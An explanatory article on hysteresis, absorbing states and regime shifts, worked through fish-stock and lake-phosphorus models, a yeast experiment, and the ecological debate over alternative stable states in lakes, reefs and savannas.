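# Hysteresis, absorbing states and regime shifts as models of irreversible collective failure

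## What it means for a failure to be irreversible

Fertiliser that washes off farmland for years can turn a clear lake green with algae. When the inflow drops, some lakes recover, but others stay green because mud on the lake bed has stored phosphorus and keeps releasing it into the water (Carpenter, *Eutrophication of aquatic ecosystems*, 2005).

Hysteresis, absorbing states and regime shifts are models of systems that stay broken after the original cause is gone. Ecologists apply them to lakes, fisheries and grasslands, physicists to magnets, and computer engineers to online services that remain overloaded after a surge of traffic has passed. They may also apply to populations of AI agents (programs built on language models that act and exchange messages with one another), since a group could settle on a false belief and hold it after its source has left. "Regime shift" is the loosest of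 the terms and covers any large, lasting change in how a system behaves. Hysteresis and absorbing states are more exact and need a few definitions first.

### State, driver and basin

The *state* of a system is the set of quantities that describe it at one moment, such as the amounts of algae and water plants in a lake, or the share of agents in a group that hold an opinion. A *driver* is an outside condition that affects the state, such as the nutrient inflow or the number of manipulative agents in the group. A *stable state*, or attractor, is one to which the system returns after a small disturbance. Its *basin of attraction* is the set of starting states from which the system ends up there, and a *basin boundary* separates two basins.

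An invented fish stock shows how these fit together. Let N be the number of fish in thousands, and let it change at the yearly rate

dN/dt = 0.1 × N × (N/20 − 1) × (1 − N/100).

The last bracket slows growth as the lake fills up. The middle bracket makes growth negative when fish are scarce, for instance because they cannot find mates. In *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems*, Holling (1973) called the density below which this happens the extinction threshold. The growth rate is zero at N = 0, 20 and 100. A stock of 25 thousand grows to 100 thousand, at first by about 470 fish a year. A stock of 15 thousand shrinks to nothing, at first by about 320 fish a year. So 0 and 100 are stable states, and 20 is the basin boundary.

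A *pulse* is a brief shock to the state. One season of heavy fishing that takes 70 thousand fish from a full stock leaves 30 thousand, and the stock recovers. A season that takes 85 thousand leaves 15 thousand, and the stock dies out even if all fishing stops. A *press* is a lasting change in the driver. If a fleet takes 6% of the stock every year, the stable state falls to 80 thousand and the basin boundary rises to 40 thousand. A pulse of 45 thousand, harmless without the fleet, is now fatal. If the fleet takes more than 8% a year, the stock dies out whatever its starting size.

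Ecologists often picture this as a ball in a landscape of valleys. The ball's position is the state, each valley is a basin, and the ridge between two valleys is the boundary. Beisner, Haydon and Cuddington (2003) used the picture to distinguish two ways of changing a system, pushing the ball and reshaping the ground under it. A pulse does the first and a press does the second.

The picture is exact for a single quantity like the fish stock, but less reliable for systems with more variables. On a drawn landscape the ball can only move left or right, so all that matters is how far a shock pushes it. In a real lake, fish, algae, plants and nutrients all vary at once, so the direction of a shock matters as well as its size. Many systems have no true landscape. Populations of predators and prey, for example, can cycle through the same values for ever, which a ball rolling downhill cannot do.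 Paige, Patterson and Hastings (2026), in *Towards a unified framework for multiple stable states in ecological systems*, note that mathematicians can often construct a substitute landscape for such systems, but advise caution about its estimates near the basin boundary, which may be fractal when there are many variables.

A drawing also makes the landscape look fixed, but a slow press disturbance can flatten a valley while the ball hardly moves. Beisner and co-authors give the example of a shallow lake. As nutrients accumulate, the clear-water valley gets shallower, until a slightly unusual spring is enough to tip the lake into the turbid state. Someone monitoring only the water's clarity would see little change before then.

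### Four meanings of "irreversible"

In the mildest kind of failure that people call irreversible, the system recovers slowly to its only stable state, as a cast-iron pan stays hot for a while after the cook turns off the flame. The remedy is to remove the cause and wait, or find a way to speed up the return. The UW–Madison Center for Limnology's *Researchers Identify Five “Phases of Recovery” for a Nutrient Polluted Lake* reports that most improvements in water quality lag behind the cuts in phosphorus for the first 40 to 50 years, and only later does recovery accelerate. Holling described lakes that drifted back towards their earlier condition after towns diverted their sewage elsewhere, and he attributed the slowness to nutrients stored in the sediment. The same mechanism keeps Carpenter's lakes green, so finding phosphorus in the sediment is not enough to establish which kind of failure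 a lake has.

A system has hysteresis when the driver value at which it collapses differs from the value at which it recovers. A traffic jam, for example, may clear only after arrivals fall well below the rate that caused it. Or suppose a lake turns turbid when nutrient inflow rises past 8 units and clears only when inflow drops below 3. At 6 units it can be either clear or turbid, depending on its past. Having two stable states at the same driver value is called *bistability*. Once the lake is turbid, a manager who brings inflow back to 7 will see no improvement, even though the lake used to be clear at that level. To restore it, the manager has to cut inflow below 3, but doesn't have to intervene directly on the algae or the fish.

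Hysteresis in this sense concerns a driver that changes and then returns to its original value. The fish stock that died after one bad season had two stable states but showed no hysteresis, because the driver did not change. Beisner and co-authors similarly say that a fixed landscape has no direct analogue of hysteresis.

Sometimes a failure persists even after the driver falls to zero. A capsized dinghy stays upside down after the wind has dropped. In the lake example, this would happen if recovery needed an inflow of −2 units, since nobody can supply a negative amount of fertiliser. Recovery then requires changing the state directly, by righting the boat or removing the algae, or changing some condition other than the original driver.

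Holling's best example comes from cattle country in the western United States, where grazing and fire prevention had let shrubs and trees such as mesquite invade grassland. A 17-year experiment that varied the intensity of grazing found that once the trees were dense enough to take most of the soil moisture, removing the cattle was not enough to bring back the grass, and someone had to cut down the trees.

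Holling's fishery cases are harder to interpret. Fishing depleted the lake sturgeon throughout the Great Lakes, the herring in Lake Erie and the whitefish in Lake Huron, and none of these stocks returned to its old level when fishing eased. Sturgeon grow slowly and mature late, so they may simply recover slowly, but Holling found the herring and whitefish more puzzling. Worsening water quality might have kept them down, but the herring had already collapsed in the early 1920s, before the worst of the deterioration. He concluded that fishing had probably moved the herring from one basin of attraction to another. Because fishing eased but did not stop, the record cannot show whether the stocks would have recovered without any fishing, as hysteresis allows, or would have stayed low even then. The perch of Windermere, in England, provide clearer evidence. Trapping began there in 1939, nobody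 had removed perch from the lake's North Basin since 1947, and Holling reported in 1973 that the population still showed no tendency to recover.

In the strictest sense, a failure is irreversible when the system enters an *absorbing state*, which its own dynamics can enter but never leave. A candle that has gone out, for example, does not relight itself. A run of chance events can carry a system out of a merely stable state, as when a freak wave rights a capsized dinghy, though the wait may be very long. The chance of leaving an absorbing state this way is exactly zero, so recovery requires outside intervention, such as lighting the candle with a match or restocking a lake that has lost all its fish.

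Whether a system needs outside help to leave an absorbing state is a separate question from how much help it needs. Without the middle bracket in the fish equation, even a tiny population can grow. An empty, isolated lake still stays empty for ever, but one breeding pair is enough to refill it. With the bracket left in, restocking fails unless it brings in more than 20 thousand fish. Paige and colleagues describe the same ambiguity. The absence of a species looks stable to a field ecologist if no individuals can arrive, but unstable to a mathematician if a small introduction would spread.

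### Irreversible relative to what

Whether each of these labels applies depends on the system and on how long the observer is prepared to wait, what interventions are available, and where the observer draws the system's boundary.

Time is the most obvious of these. Carpenter's lakes may need a thousand years to recover, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Study shows eutrophic lakes may not recover for a millennium*. If they do recover in that time, a mathematician would class the failure as slow recovery, but it is permanent for anyone who wants to swim there. Paige and colleagues require a stable state to persist only over "ecologically relevant timescales". They also think that field data may never settle whether a given state is truly stable or just very slow to pass. The difference matters in practice because only a passing state ends without help, so a manager who cannot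 tell which one is present has to plan for both.

Whether a failure is irreversible depends just as much on the available interventions. Losing grassland to trees is irreversible for a rancher who can only move cattle, but not for a neighbour with the equipment to clear the trees. Carpenter includes such a condition when he calls the eutrophication of lakes in farming regions "not reversible unless there are substantial changes in soil management". Omitting the condition would make the claim much stronger than the one he made.

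Most of the confusion about irreversibility seems to come from where the system's boundary is drawn. Holling observed that the heavily disturbed ecosystems that recovered were mostly open ones, where species could move back in from elsewhere. A lake that has lost its fish is in an absorbing state if the model includes only the lake, but may not be if the model also includes a river connecting it to other lakes.

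Where we draw the system's boundary also determines whether the original cause has gone. Carpenter argued that in farming regions the slow leak of phosphorus from overfertilised soil may matter more than the phosphorus in lake mud. Suppose every farmer in the region stops spreading fertiliser. If the system is the lake, the driver is still present, because phosphorus keeps arriving from the fields. Even a lake with only one stable state would stay green under those conditions. If the system includes the surrounding farmland, the driver has gone and the stored phosphorus is part of the system's state. Both descriptions are correct, but they lead to different diagnoses of why the lake stays green.

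Beisner and co-authors suggest, as a rule of thumb, that quantities that respond quickly to the rest of the system belong in the state, while those that respond slowly or not at all can be treated as drivers. A fishing fleet is a driver if it fishes at the same rate however many fish are left, but it is part of the state if it grows and shrinks with the stock.

### Where the ideas come from

The Scottish physicist James Ewing coined the word "hysteresis" in the early 1880s, from a Greek word for lagging behind, to describe how iron responds to a magnetic field. Iron becomes magnetised as the field gets stronger, and some of the magnetisation remains when the field returns to zero. Removing it requires a field in the opposite direction. In some lakes, the damage caused by fertiliser also remains after the flow of fertiliser stops, but it cannot be undone in the same way because the flow cannot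 go below zero.

In ecology, Paige and colleagues trace the idea that one environment can have several possible outcomes to the botanist A. S. Watt, who in 1947 described plant communities that formed different kinds of patches under similar conditions. Richard Lewontin gave the idea a mathematical basis in 1969. In passages that Beisner and co-authors quote, he argued that a community governed by linear equations can have only one stable composition with all its species present, while nonlinear equations allow several. In a 1973 paper, Holling supplied the term "domain of attraction" (another name for a basin of attraction) and urged ecologists to focus less on how steady a population is and more on whether it will persist.

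The evidence was weaker than the theory from early on. In 1974 John Sutherland studied the animals that settle on underwater surfaces and declared that "multiple stable points are an undeniable reality", but he could not replicate his results. Three years later Robert May applied Lewontin's approach to grazing, harvesting, insect pests and human parasites, using simple models to show how a second stable state can arise from the interactions of only one or two species.

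## How feedback produces two stable states and hysteresis

May's models could produce a second stable state with only one or two species because this depends less on the number of species than on *positive feedback*, a loop in which a change in the state causes more change in the same direction. In deep lakes, for example, dead algae sink and rot, which uses up the oxygen near the bottom. Iron in the mud binds phosphorus while the water above it contains oxygen and releases it once the oxygen is gone. The phosphorus then feeds more algae. Shallow lakes have another loop, in which water plants hold the mud in place, which keeps the water clear and lets in the light the plants need.

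A loop can be positive even when every link in it is negative. If two species compete, more of the first means fewer of the second, which in turn means more of the first. Paige and colleagues find the sign of a loop by multiplying the signs of its links. They also cite a theorem, conjectured by Thomas and proved by Soulé in 2003, which implies that a model of rate equations can have two stable states only if it contains a positive loop.

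A positive feedback loop does not always produce two stable states, as their competition model shows. In the model, a population of 1 is the size a species would reach alone, and a few migrants of both species keep arriving. If a competitor does twice as much harm as a member of the same species, one species ends up at about 0.89 and the other at about 0.11, and the starting numbers determine which is which. If a competitor does half as much harm as a member of the same species, both species settle at about 0.75 from any starting point. The loop is positive in both cases, but in the second it is too weak to overcome the limits that each species puts on its own growth.

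### Why the response has to be S-shaped

A strong feedback does not always produce two stable states. Suppose that a lake loses phosphorus in proportion to the amount in its water, and that the feedback is phosphorus returning from the mud. At both the clear and the turbid stable states, a small rise in phosphorus must increase the losses by more than it increases the return from the mud, or the rise would continue. At the basin boundary between them, it must increase the return by more than the losses, because a lake slightly above the boundary moves further away from it. As phosphorus rises, the return must therefore grow slowly at first, then faster than the losses, then slowly again.

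Simpler curves do not produce two stable states. If the return is proportional to the phosphorus in the water, either losses always exceed the return and there is one stable state, or the return always exceeds losses and phosphorus grows without limit. If the return starts steep and then levels off, any steady inflow gives a single stable state.

The S-shape is plausible in lakes. Gromov and Upmann (2021), in *Dynamics and Economics of Shallow Lakes*, describe sediments that store phosphorus up to a critical level, then release it rapidly, and finally approach a maximum rate of release. The usual formula for the release is x^q/(1 + x^q), where x is the phosphorus in the water and q controls how steep the middle of the curve is. There is only one equilibrium (a level at which phosphorus neither rises nor falls) when q is below 1, but there can be one or three when q is above 1. Most authors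 choose q = 2 because it keeps the algebra manageable.

### The lake model

Carpenter, Ludwig and Brock (1999), in *Management of eutrophication for lakes subject to potentially irreversible change*, asked how a lake responds when its managers cut the inflow of phosphorus. Mäler, Xepapadeas and de Zeeuw (2000), in *The Economics of Shallow Lakes*, write a standard version of the model as

dP/dt = L − sP + rP²/(m² + P²).

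P is the phosphorus in the water, L the inflow and s the rate of loss. The last term is the recycling from the sediment. It can never exceed r, and it reaches half of r when P equals m. Measuring phosphorus in units of m, inflow in units of r and time in units of m/r leaves only two constants:

dx/dt = a − bx + x²/(1 + x²).

The inflow a is the driver. The constant b equals sm/r, which compares the lake's losses with the maximum recycling from its sediment, so a low b means a strong feedback. The last term represents the whole loop through algae, oxygen and mud, in which phosphorus in the water causes the sediment to release more.

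On a graph, the equilibria are the points where the S-shaped recycling curve crosses the straight line bx − a, which is the loss minus the inflow. Phosphorus rises where the curve is above the line and falls where it is below. Raising the inflow shifts the line down, and raising b makes it steeper.

With b = 0.6 and a = 0.1, the crossings are at x = 1/3, 1/2 and 1. At x = 1, for example, the lake gains 0.1 from inflow and 0.5 from recycling, and it loses 0.6. A lake at x = 0.4 drifts down to the clear state at 1/3, while a lake at 0.6 drifts up to the turbid state at 1, so the basin boundary is 1/2.

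As the inflow increases, the line slides down and the two lower crossings move towards each other, until the line only just touches the curve. At that inflow the clear state meets the basin boundary and both disappear. This is a *fold*. A second fold lies at a lower inflow, where the turbid state meets the boundary. At either fold the line and the curve have the same slope, so

b = 2x/(1 + x²)².

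Solving this for x gives the phosphorus level at the fold, and the inflow there is a = bx − x²/(1 + x²).

The right-hand side of the first equation is the slope of the recycling curve. The slope is greatest at x = 1/√3 (about 0.58), where it equals 3√3/8 (about 0.65). There are two folds if b is below this maximum and none if b is above it, because the equation then has no solution.

### Reversible, hysteretic and permanent collapse

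Carpenter and his co-authors sorted eutrophic (nutrient-overloaded) lakes into three groups by how they respond when only phosphorus inflow is cut. Each group corresponds to a range of b.

When b is above 0.65, the lake is reversible. Each inflow has exactly one stable state, so returning the inflow to its old value eventually returns the lake to its old state.

When b is between 0.5 and 0.65, the lake has hysteresis. At b = 0.55, the clear state disappears when the inflow rises above 0.083, and phosphorus climbs from 0.34 to about 1.28. Cutting the inflow to 0.08 or 0.06 lowers phosphorus a little but leaves the lake turbid. The lake recovers only when the inflow falls below 0.047, and phosphorus then drops from 0.90 to about 0.11.

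When b is below 0.5, the turbid state persists even with no inflow. At b = 0.45, the lake collapses at an inflow of 0.054, and it cannot recover through reduced inflow alone because the formula gives a recovery fold at −0.053 and inflow cannot be negative. If inflow falls to zero after the collapse, phosphorus settles at about 1.60. The lake also has a clear state at zero inflow, but reaching it requires lowering phosphorus below the basin boundary at 0.63 by some other means, such as removing it from the water. *Skill (or lack thereof) of data-model fusion techniques*, a study of warning signals that uses a year-by-year version of the model, calls this boundary the critical phosphorus threshold.

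| Loss rate b | Inflow at collapse | Inflow at recovery | Cut needed after collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.102 | 0.090 | 12% |
| 0.55 | 0.083 | 0.047 | 43% |
| 0.51 | 0.070 | 0.010 | 86% |
| 0.45 | 0.054 | −0.053 | no cut is enough |

The constant b determines all of this. The size of the original shock and how long the pollution lasted matter only if they change b. The collapse itself is a poor guide to b, because phosphorus jumps to a high level in every row of the table.

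Hysteresis requires only that, at some phosphorus level, an extra unit in the water increases recycling from the mud by more than it increases the lake's losses. The steepest slope of the recycling curve is about 0.65, so the loss rate b must be below that. For the turbid state to survive at zero inflow, recycling has to replace everything the lake loses. Recycling per unit of phosphorus is x/(1 + x²), which is never larger than 0.5, so b must be 0.5 or less. When b is between 0.5 and 0.65, the feedback is strong enough to delay recovery but too weak to sustain the turbid state without inflow.

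Mäler and co-authors point out that when the loss rate b is too low for any cut in inflow to work, a manager can still change b, for instance by releasing certain fish.

Their paper also lets people choose the inflow to the b = 0.6 lake. Two communities share the lake, and each weighs the profit from farming against the value of clean water. If they cooperate, the best total inflow is 0.1 and the lake is clear. If each looks after its own interests, there are two outcomes in which neither community gains by changing its own inflow alone. One is a clear lake with a total inflow of 0.101, and the other is a turbid lake with 0.211. If communities in the turbid outcome agree to cooperate and cut the total inflow to 0.1, the lake stays turbid. They have to cut it to about 0.09 to clear the lake before they can return to 0.1.

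### How far to trust the numbers

The limits of 0.5 and 0.65 apply only to one particular curve. Gromov and Upmann note that an exponent above 2 leaves the general picture much the same, but with q = 8 the limits rise to about 0.69 and 2.03. A steeper response therefore widens the range with hysteresis far more than the range in which collapse is permanent. Mäler and colleagues add that estimates of the model's constants vary considerably from lake to lake, so the equation doesn't support a general conclusion about lakes.

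More detailed models can have the same pair of folds. *Food-web stability signals critical transitions in temperate shallow lakes* simulates a whole lake ecosystem and finds two stable states when the phosphorus load is between 1.3 and 3.7 milligrams per square metre per day. If the simulated lake collapses at the upper end of that range, the load must fall by about 65% for it to recover. Hysteresis therefore does not depend on reducing the lake to one equation, although field evidence is needed to show whether real lakes behave this way.

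A more serious weakness of the one-variable model is that its sediment never runs out of phosphorus, so at b = 0.45 it keeps supplying the lake for ever, even with zero inflow. The model in *Time scale of resilience loss* tracks sediment phosphorus as a second variable, and the strength of the recycling rises and falls with it. Years of pollution therefore push the lake towards a fold and also strengthen the feedback, which is the same as lowering b.

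With that model's constants and its exponent of 8, a lake has hysteresis only if its sediment holds more than about 53 grams of phosphorus per square metre. Above about 157 grams, the turbid state persists even with no inflow. These figures assume that the amount in the sediment is fixed. If the sediment can lose phosphorus, a turbid lake that starts with 200 grams and receives no more loses phosphorus through its outlet and clears within a century. So a failure that is permanent in the one-variable model is slowly reversed when the model also tracks the phosphorus in the sediment.

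### Three ways to tip

Paige and colleagues list three mechanisms that can tip a system from one state to another, which differ in what the driver does.

In the first, the driver slowly crosses a fold. Ecologists call this bifurcation-induced tipping. A bifurcation is any point where the number or stability of the equilibria changes. The lake with b = 0.55 tips this way when its inflow slowly rises past 0.083.

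A lake can still recover for a while after the inflow crosses a fold. Suppose the inflow has been steady at 0.06, which puts the clear state at 0.15 and the boundary at 0.66, and then rises to 0.10. The clear state disappears, but phosphorus climbs slowly because gains and losses still almost balance. It takes about 22 units of time to reach 0.66, roughly twelve times the average time phosphorus stays in the water. If the inflow returns to 0.06 before then, the lake recovers.

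Noise can tip a lake even if its driver never gets near a fold. A storm that washes soil into the water adds a pulse of phosphorus, and a large enough pulse carries the lake over the basin boundary. The b = 0.6 lake is vulnerable to this at the supposedly best inflow of 0.1, where only 0.17 units of phosphorus separate the clear state from the boundary. Cutting the inflow to 0.09 triples that distance to 0.51. Carpenter and his co-authors similarly found that the most profitable level of pollution is usually lower once the model includes random weather, delays in carrying out policy or uncertainty about the lake, and they advised managers to set lower targets than the simple model gives.

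In the third mechanism, rate-induced tipping, the driver moves the stable state faster than the system can follow. This requires neither a fold nor a shock. A glass on a tablecloth, for example, travels with the cloth if someone pulls it slowly but gets left behind if they pull it fast.

A small invented model makes this exact. Let p be the position of the stable state, and let u be the distance by which the system lags behind it. The system moves towards p at speed u(1 − u), so it catches up as long as u is less than 1, and moves away if u is greater. If p moves at a steady speed v, the lag changes at the rate

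du/dt = v − u(1 − u).

The system's top speed is 1/4, reached at a lag of u = 1/2. If p moves at v = 0.2, the lag settles at 0.28 and the system keeps up, but at v = 0.3 the lag passes 1 after about 10 units of time and the system never returns, even if p then stops. Freezing p at any moment would show the same stable state with the same basin around it, so a search for folds would give no warning.

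Rate-induced tipping can happen only if the boundary between the two stable states moves past the system's current state. This cannot happen in the one-variable lake when inflow rises towards the fold without crossing it. Rising inflow moves the clear state up towards the boundary, but a lake that lags behind is below the clear state and therefore still on the safe side of the boundary.

Keeping the driver away from the fold prevents the shift that crossing it would cause. It also makes a shift caused by noise less likely, because a larger shock is then needed. It may not prevent a shift caused by the driver changing too quickly, where the remedy is to change the driver more slowly.

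### Abrupt changes without hysteresis

A sudden change can be reversible, though people often treat it as a sign that a system will be hard to restore. *Network Resilience* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2020) opens by saying that many systems shift "abruptly and irreversibly" at a tipping point. In the lake model with b = 0.66, however, there are no folds, so each inflow has one stable state and there is no hysteresis. Raising the inflow rate by 9%, from 0.126 to 0.138, still doubles the phosphorus in the water from 0.4 to 0.8. Lowering the inflow rate back to 0.126 returns the phosphorus to 0.4.

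If farming around the lake keeps the inflow at the higher level for decades, that inflow sustains the doubling for as long. The doubling is then a regime shift in the loose sense of a large and lasting change. A regime shift can also follow a sudden jump in the driver, without any feedback.

A small change in b can still separate a steep but reversible response from one with hysteresis. As b rises towards 0.65, the two folds move together and meet at an inflow of 0.125, at a point called a cusp. When b is slightly higher, the lake still responds very steeply to inflow, but it follows the same path whether inflow is rising or falling. Spiliotis, Russo and colleagues (2019), in *Analytical and Numerical Bifurcation Analysis of a Forest-Grassland Ecosystem Model*, found a cusp in a model where grassland turns into forest at an S-shaped rate and people replant or clear trees according to which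 they prefer. Their model also has folds at which a repeating cycle disappears, so a sudden change can end a steady oscillation as well as a steady level.

Near a cusp, a slow response can easily look like hysteresis. When phosphorus is around 0.58, the b = 0.66 lake takes about 60 times as long to return to equilibrium as phosphorus normally stays in the water. If a manager raises the inflow over a few years and then lowers it again, phosphorus lags behind in both directions, and a plot of phosphorus against inflow shows two separate paths. Changing the inflow more slowly can distinguish this lag from hysteresis. A gap that comes only from lag shrinks towards zero, while a gap between two folds remains however slowly the inflow changes.

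## The dispute over alternative stable states in ecosystems

Changing the driver more slowly would distinguish lag from hysteresis in a real lake too, but nobody can raise and lower a lake's nutrient inflow over several decades and then repeat the experiment at half the speed. Ecologists have therefore argued since Sutherland's work in the 1970s about whether the ecosystems they study have second stable states, called *alternative stable states*, or only appear to.

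### What would count as proof

The definition of bistability implies an experiment that would settle the dispute. A researcher sets up copies of a system under identical conditions, starts them in different states and waits. If the copies end up in different states and stay there, the system has at least two stable states. Paige and colleagues give this standard, which goes back to criteria that Joseph Connell and Wayne Sousa published in 1983 and to later work by Peter Petraitis. Critics of the early field reports found that researchers often had not shown that the patches they compared had the same conditions, or had not ruled out an outside force that kept one patch from changing. The stricter critics also wanted comparisons at the smallest scale that matters to the ecological community, and a small area does leave less room for unmeasured differences.

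How long the copies must remain in different states depends on how long their organisms live. Trees can survive for centuries after the conditions in which they sprouted have gone, so the survival of an old stand is weak evidence of stability until a new generation has replaced it.

To prove hysteresis, the researcher must also show that the system returns by a different path. Petraitis considers presses more informative than pulses for this, since a pulse leaves the driver unchanged.

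Most ecosystems are too large for such experiments, and few people would let researchers damage a reef to see whether it recovers. Researchers usually survey many sites at once instead and treat them as snapshots of one site at different times. If sites with similar conditions fall into two groups, with few in between, the groups may be two stable states. Paige and colleagues point out that this works only if the sites include both basins and each site has had time to settle. Unnoticed differences between sites can produce the same pattern. If half the sites in a region are on clay and half on sand, and each soil supports only one kind of vegetation, the sites will fall into two groups even though each has a single stable state.

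### Two stable states in the laboratory

Experiments with yeast can meet the first standard. Dai, Vorselen and colleagues (2012), in *Generic Indicators for Loss of Resilience Before a Tipping Point*, grew budding yeast in sucrose, a sugar that the cells break down outside themselves, so each cell feeds partly on what its neighbours release. As a result, growth per cell was about 40% higher at intermediate densities than at low ones. Each day the researchers moved a small fraction of every culture, for example 1 part in 750, into fresh medium. This dilution acts like a death rate and was the driver in the experiment.

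At a dilution factor of 750, cultures that started above a critical density settled at a steady density, while those that started below it died out. Of the replicates that started close to the critical density, some survived and others died out. The team repeated the experiment at eight dilution factors. At 250 the cultures always survived, from 500 to 1,600 the outcome depended on the starting density, and at higher values every culture collapsed. As the dilution factor rose, the stable density fell and the critical density rose, until the two met at a fold bifurcation. In a separate test, the researchers exposed cultures to added salt for one day. Those at low dilution factors recovered, and those at higher ones died out.

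Yeast experiments are also quick. A culture that holds steady when diluted 750-fold each day has to grow 750-fold between transfers, which takes nine or ten doublings a day, or about 57 in six days. A forest whose trees take 30 years to replace themselves would need about 1,700 years to go through as many generations.

The evidence for hysteresis is less direct, because each culture in this mapping experiment stayed at one dilution factor. The map implies that a sparse, shrinking culture would be certain to recover only if the dilution factor fell below a threshold somewhere between 250 and 500, far below the value at which a dense culture collapses. A culture with no living cells would not recover at any dilution factor, since extinction is an absorbing state. The position of the fold is also uncertain. *Rate of recovery from perturbations as a means to forecast future stability* reports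 a later experiment of the same kind, in which the population was stable at a dilution factor of 1,400 and went extinct at 1,600. A model fitted to the data put the fold at about 1,505.

### Shallow lakes

Plants help keep shallow lakes clear by holding the mud in place, but the case for two stable states also rests on other feedbacks. *Alternative Attractors of Shallow Lakes* (Scheffer, 2001) includes the effects of animals. In a turbid lake, fish searching for food stir up the bare mud and make the water murkier. The tiny animals that eat algae have no plants to hide in, so they fall prey to fish. In a clear lake, plants also take up nutrients that would otherwise feed algae.

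The sceptics accept most of this but doubt that the feedback is strong and lasting enough to hold a lake in either state for long. If it were, lakes with similar nutrient levels should be either clear or turbid, with nothing in between. Davidson, Sayer and colleagues (2023), in *Bimodality and alternative equilibria do not help explain long-term patterns*, looked for this split in 2,986 summer averages from 902 lakes in Denmark and the north-eastern United States, all with a mean depth of about 3 metres or less. They compared nutrient levels with chlorophyll-a, a pigment that indicates how much algae the water contains, first for single summers and then for averages of up to five years.

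Davidson and colleagues simulated lakes with and without two stable states to find out what two states would look like in such data. When the simulated lakes had two states, averaging over more years did not improve a straight-line fit between nutrients and chlorophyll, and the distributions of both the fit's errors and the chlorophyll values increasingly developed two peaks. In the real lakes, averaging over more years improved the fit, and no second peak appeared. Phosphorus explained 44% of the variation in chlorophyll in single summers across all the lakes, and 83% in the five-year averages. They concluded that the theory "does not stand the test of time".

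Comparing those two percentages overstates the effect of averaging, because only 99 lakes had enough data for a five-year average. In single summers from those 99 lakes, phosphorus explained 70%. So averaging accounts for 13 of the 39 percentage points, and the change in the set of lakes accounts for the rest.

Comparing lakes with the same amount of phosphorus in the water has a more basic problem. In the lake equation, that amount is the state, and the inflow is the driver. With b = 0.55 and an inflow of 0.06, a lake can settle at a phosphorus level of either 0.15 or 1.12. If algae increase in proportion to phosphorus, a clear lake and a turbid lake with this inflow lie on the same straight line, and the fit looks excellent. Davidson and colleagues' result is therefore good evidence against a strong feedback through plants and fish, which would change the amount of algae at a given phosphorus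 level. It is much weaker evidence against a feedback through the mud, which changes the phosphorus level itself. A distribution of chlorophyll with two peaks could still reveal a feedback through the mud, but differences in inflow and depth between lakes would blur the peaks.

Davidson and colleagues attribute the apparent second states to slow responses. Fish and water plants have taken 10 to 15 years to respond to changes in nutrients, and the structure of the mud changes over decades. Lakes where managers removed fish without cutting nutrients typically turned turbid again within 5 to 10 years. In a 2023 conference abstract, Davidson and Sayer add sediment records from three shallow lakes that lost their plants after decades of gradual biological change.

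A slow response can be hard to tell from a stable state. Suppose the lake with b = 0.55 is turbid at an inflow of 0.06, and its managers cut the inflow to 0.045, just below the recovery fold. The stable turbid state no longer exists, but phosphorus falls very slowly near the level at which that state disappeared. If phosphorus stays in the water for a year on average, its level takes about 59 years to fall to 0.3, including 35 years between 1.0 and 0.8. Ecologists call this a *long transient*. Someone who monitored the lake for twenty of those years would probably report a stable turbid state.

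Defenders of the theory also have newer evidence. *Integrating water depth to predict the threshold of collapse and recovery* (2025) surveyed lakes with a wide range of depths. Sites with and without plants overlapped along the whole range of water clarity, but a folded pattern emerged once the analysis included depth. The survey estimated that plants collapse when the water is transparent to only 6% of its depth and recover when it is transparent to 53%. This gap is large, but it comes from comparing sites rather than following individual lakes through collapse and recovery. Plants also clear the water around them, so sites with plants would have somewhat clearer water even if there were only one stable state.

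### Coral reefs

On coral reefs, the proposed feedback depends on fish that graze on seaweed. Grazing opens up space for more coral to settle where coral is already abundant, but a moderate number of fish cannot keep seaweed down once it is abundant. Rocha, Schill and colleagues (2025) describe in *Regime shifts and transformations in social-ecological systems* how the seaweed then occupies the space and traps sediment, so that fewer young corals establish themselves. If this happens on many reefs in a region, the supply of new coral may fail even on reefs that are still healthy.

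The ecologist Peter Mumby and co-workers showed that a simple model of this loop has two stable states. According to Paige and colleagues, critics replied that there was no worldwide evidence of reefs tipping into a seaweed state and questioned using a curve with hysteresis to describe the change. Mumby's group acknowledged that experimental evidence is hard to get because reefs change slowly and are repeatedly disturbed. A reef still recovering from the last disturbance has not had time to settle, so a survey of many reefs cannot safely replace a long record of one.

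The usual definition of a regime shift does not help much in distinguishing one from a long transient. Rocha and colleagues report that coral scientists expect a "phase shift", their name for a regime shift, to last at least five years, but many long transients would also last that long.

### Forest and savanna

The evidence for two states in the tropics comes mainly from satellites. Tree cover is about 80% in forests and about 20% in savannas, with few sites in between, according to *Alternative stable states of microbiome structure and soil ecosystem functions* (2025). Paige and colleagues note that forest and savanna both occur where rainfall is intermediate. The most widely accepted explanation is fire. Savanna grass burns regularly, which keeps the canopy open. Where the canopy is closed, it suppresses the grass and limits how far a fire can spread.

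Rocha and colleagues cite observational studies that put the change from forest to savanna at about 1,500 millimetres of rain a year and the reverse change at about 2,000. If both thresholds applied to the same patch of land, it would show hysteresis, because a forest lost in a dry period would not return until rainfall was a third higher than when it disappeared. Satellite counts of tree cover cannot exclude the main rival explanation, which is that forest and savanna sites differ in ways other than rainfall, such as soil, and that each site has only one stable state.

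The satellite method could also miss real bistability. Forests return water to the air and some of it falls again as rain, so a region that lost its forest would become drier. The region's two possible states would then have different rainfall, and comparing forest and savanna sites with equal rainfall would fail to match them. Comparing lakes with equal phosphorus can fail to match the two states of a single lake in the same way. Paige and colleagues mention recent work suggesting that, when this feedback is included, bistability is more common than the surveys indicate.

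### Searching for thresholds across ecosystems

In 2020 the ecologist Helmut Hillebrand and his co-workers looked for thresholds in 36 meta-analyses (studies that combine the results of many earlier ones), which covered 4,601 measured responses of many ecosystems to pressures such as warming, fertiliser and fishing. Stronger pressure usually changed the size of the response, but only 3 of the 36 data sets showed statistical evidence of a threshold, as Hillebrand explained in idw's *Are tipping points suitable concepts for developing environmental policies?* (2020). None of the 36 showed responses that fell into two separate groups.

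Hillebrand allowed that the thresholds might exist but be undetectable by his team's method. A doctoral student, Julian Merder, simulated data with and without thresholds, and the tests distinguished them well when there was little noise. With moderate noise, the test for two groups failed completely. Pooling data from many ecosystems can also hide thresholds. If each of a hundred ponds collapses abruptly, but at its own nutrient level, the share of ponds that have collapsed rises smoothly as nutrients increase. The pooled data are therefore good evidence against a threshold that many ecosystems share, but little evidence about whether any single ecosystem has one.

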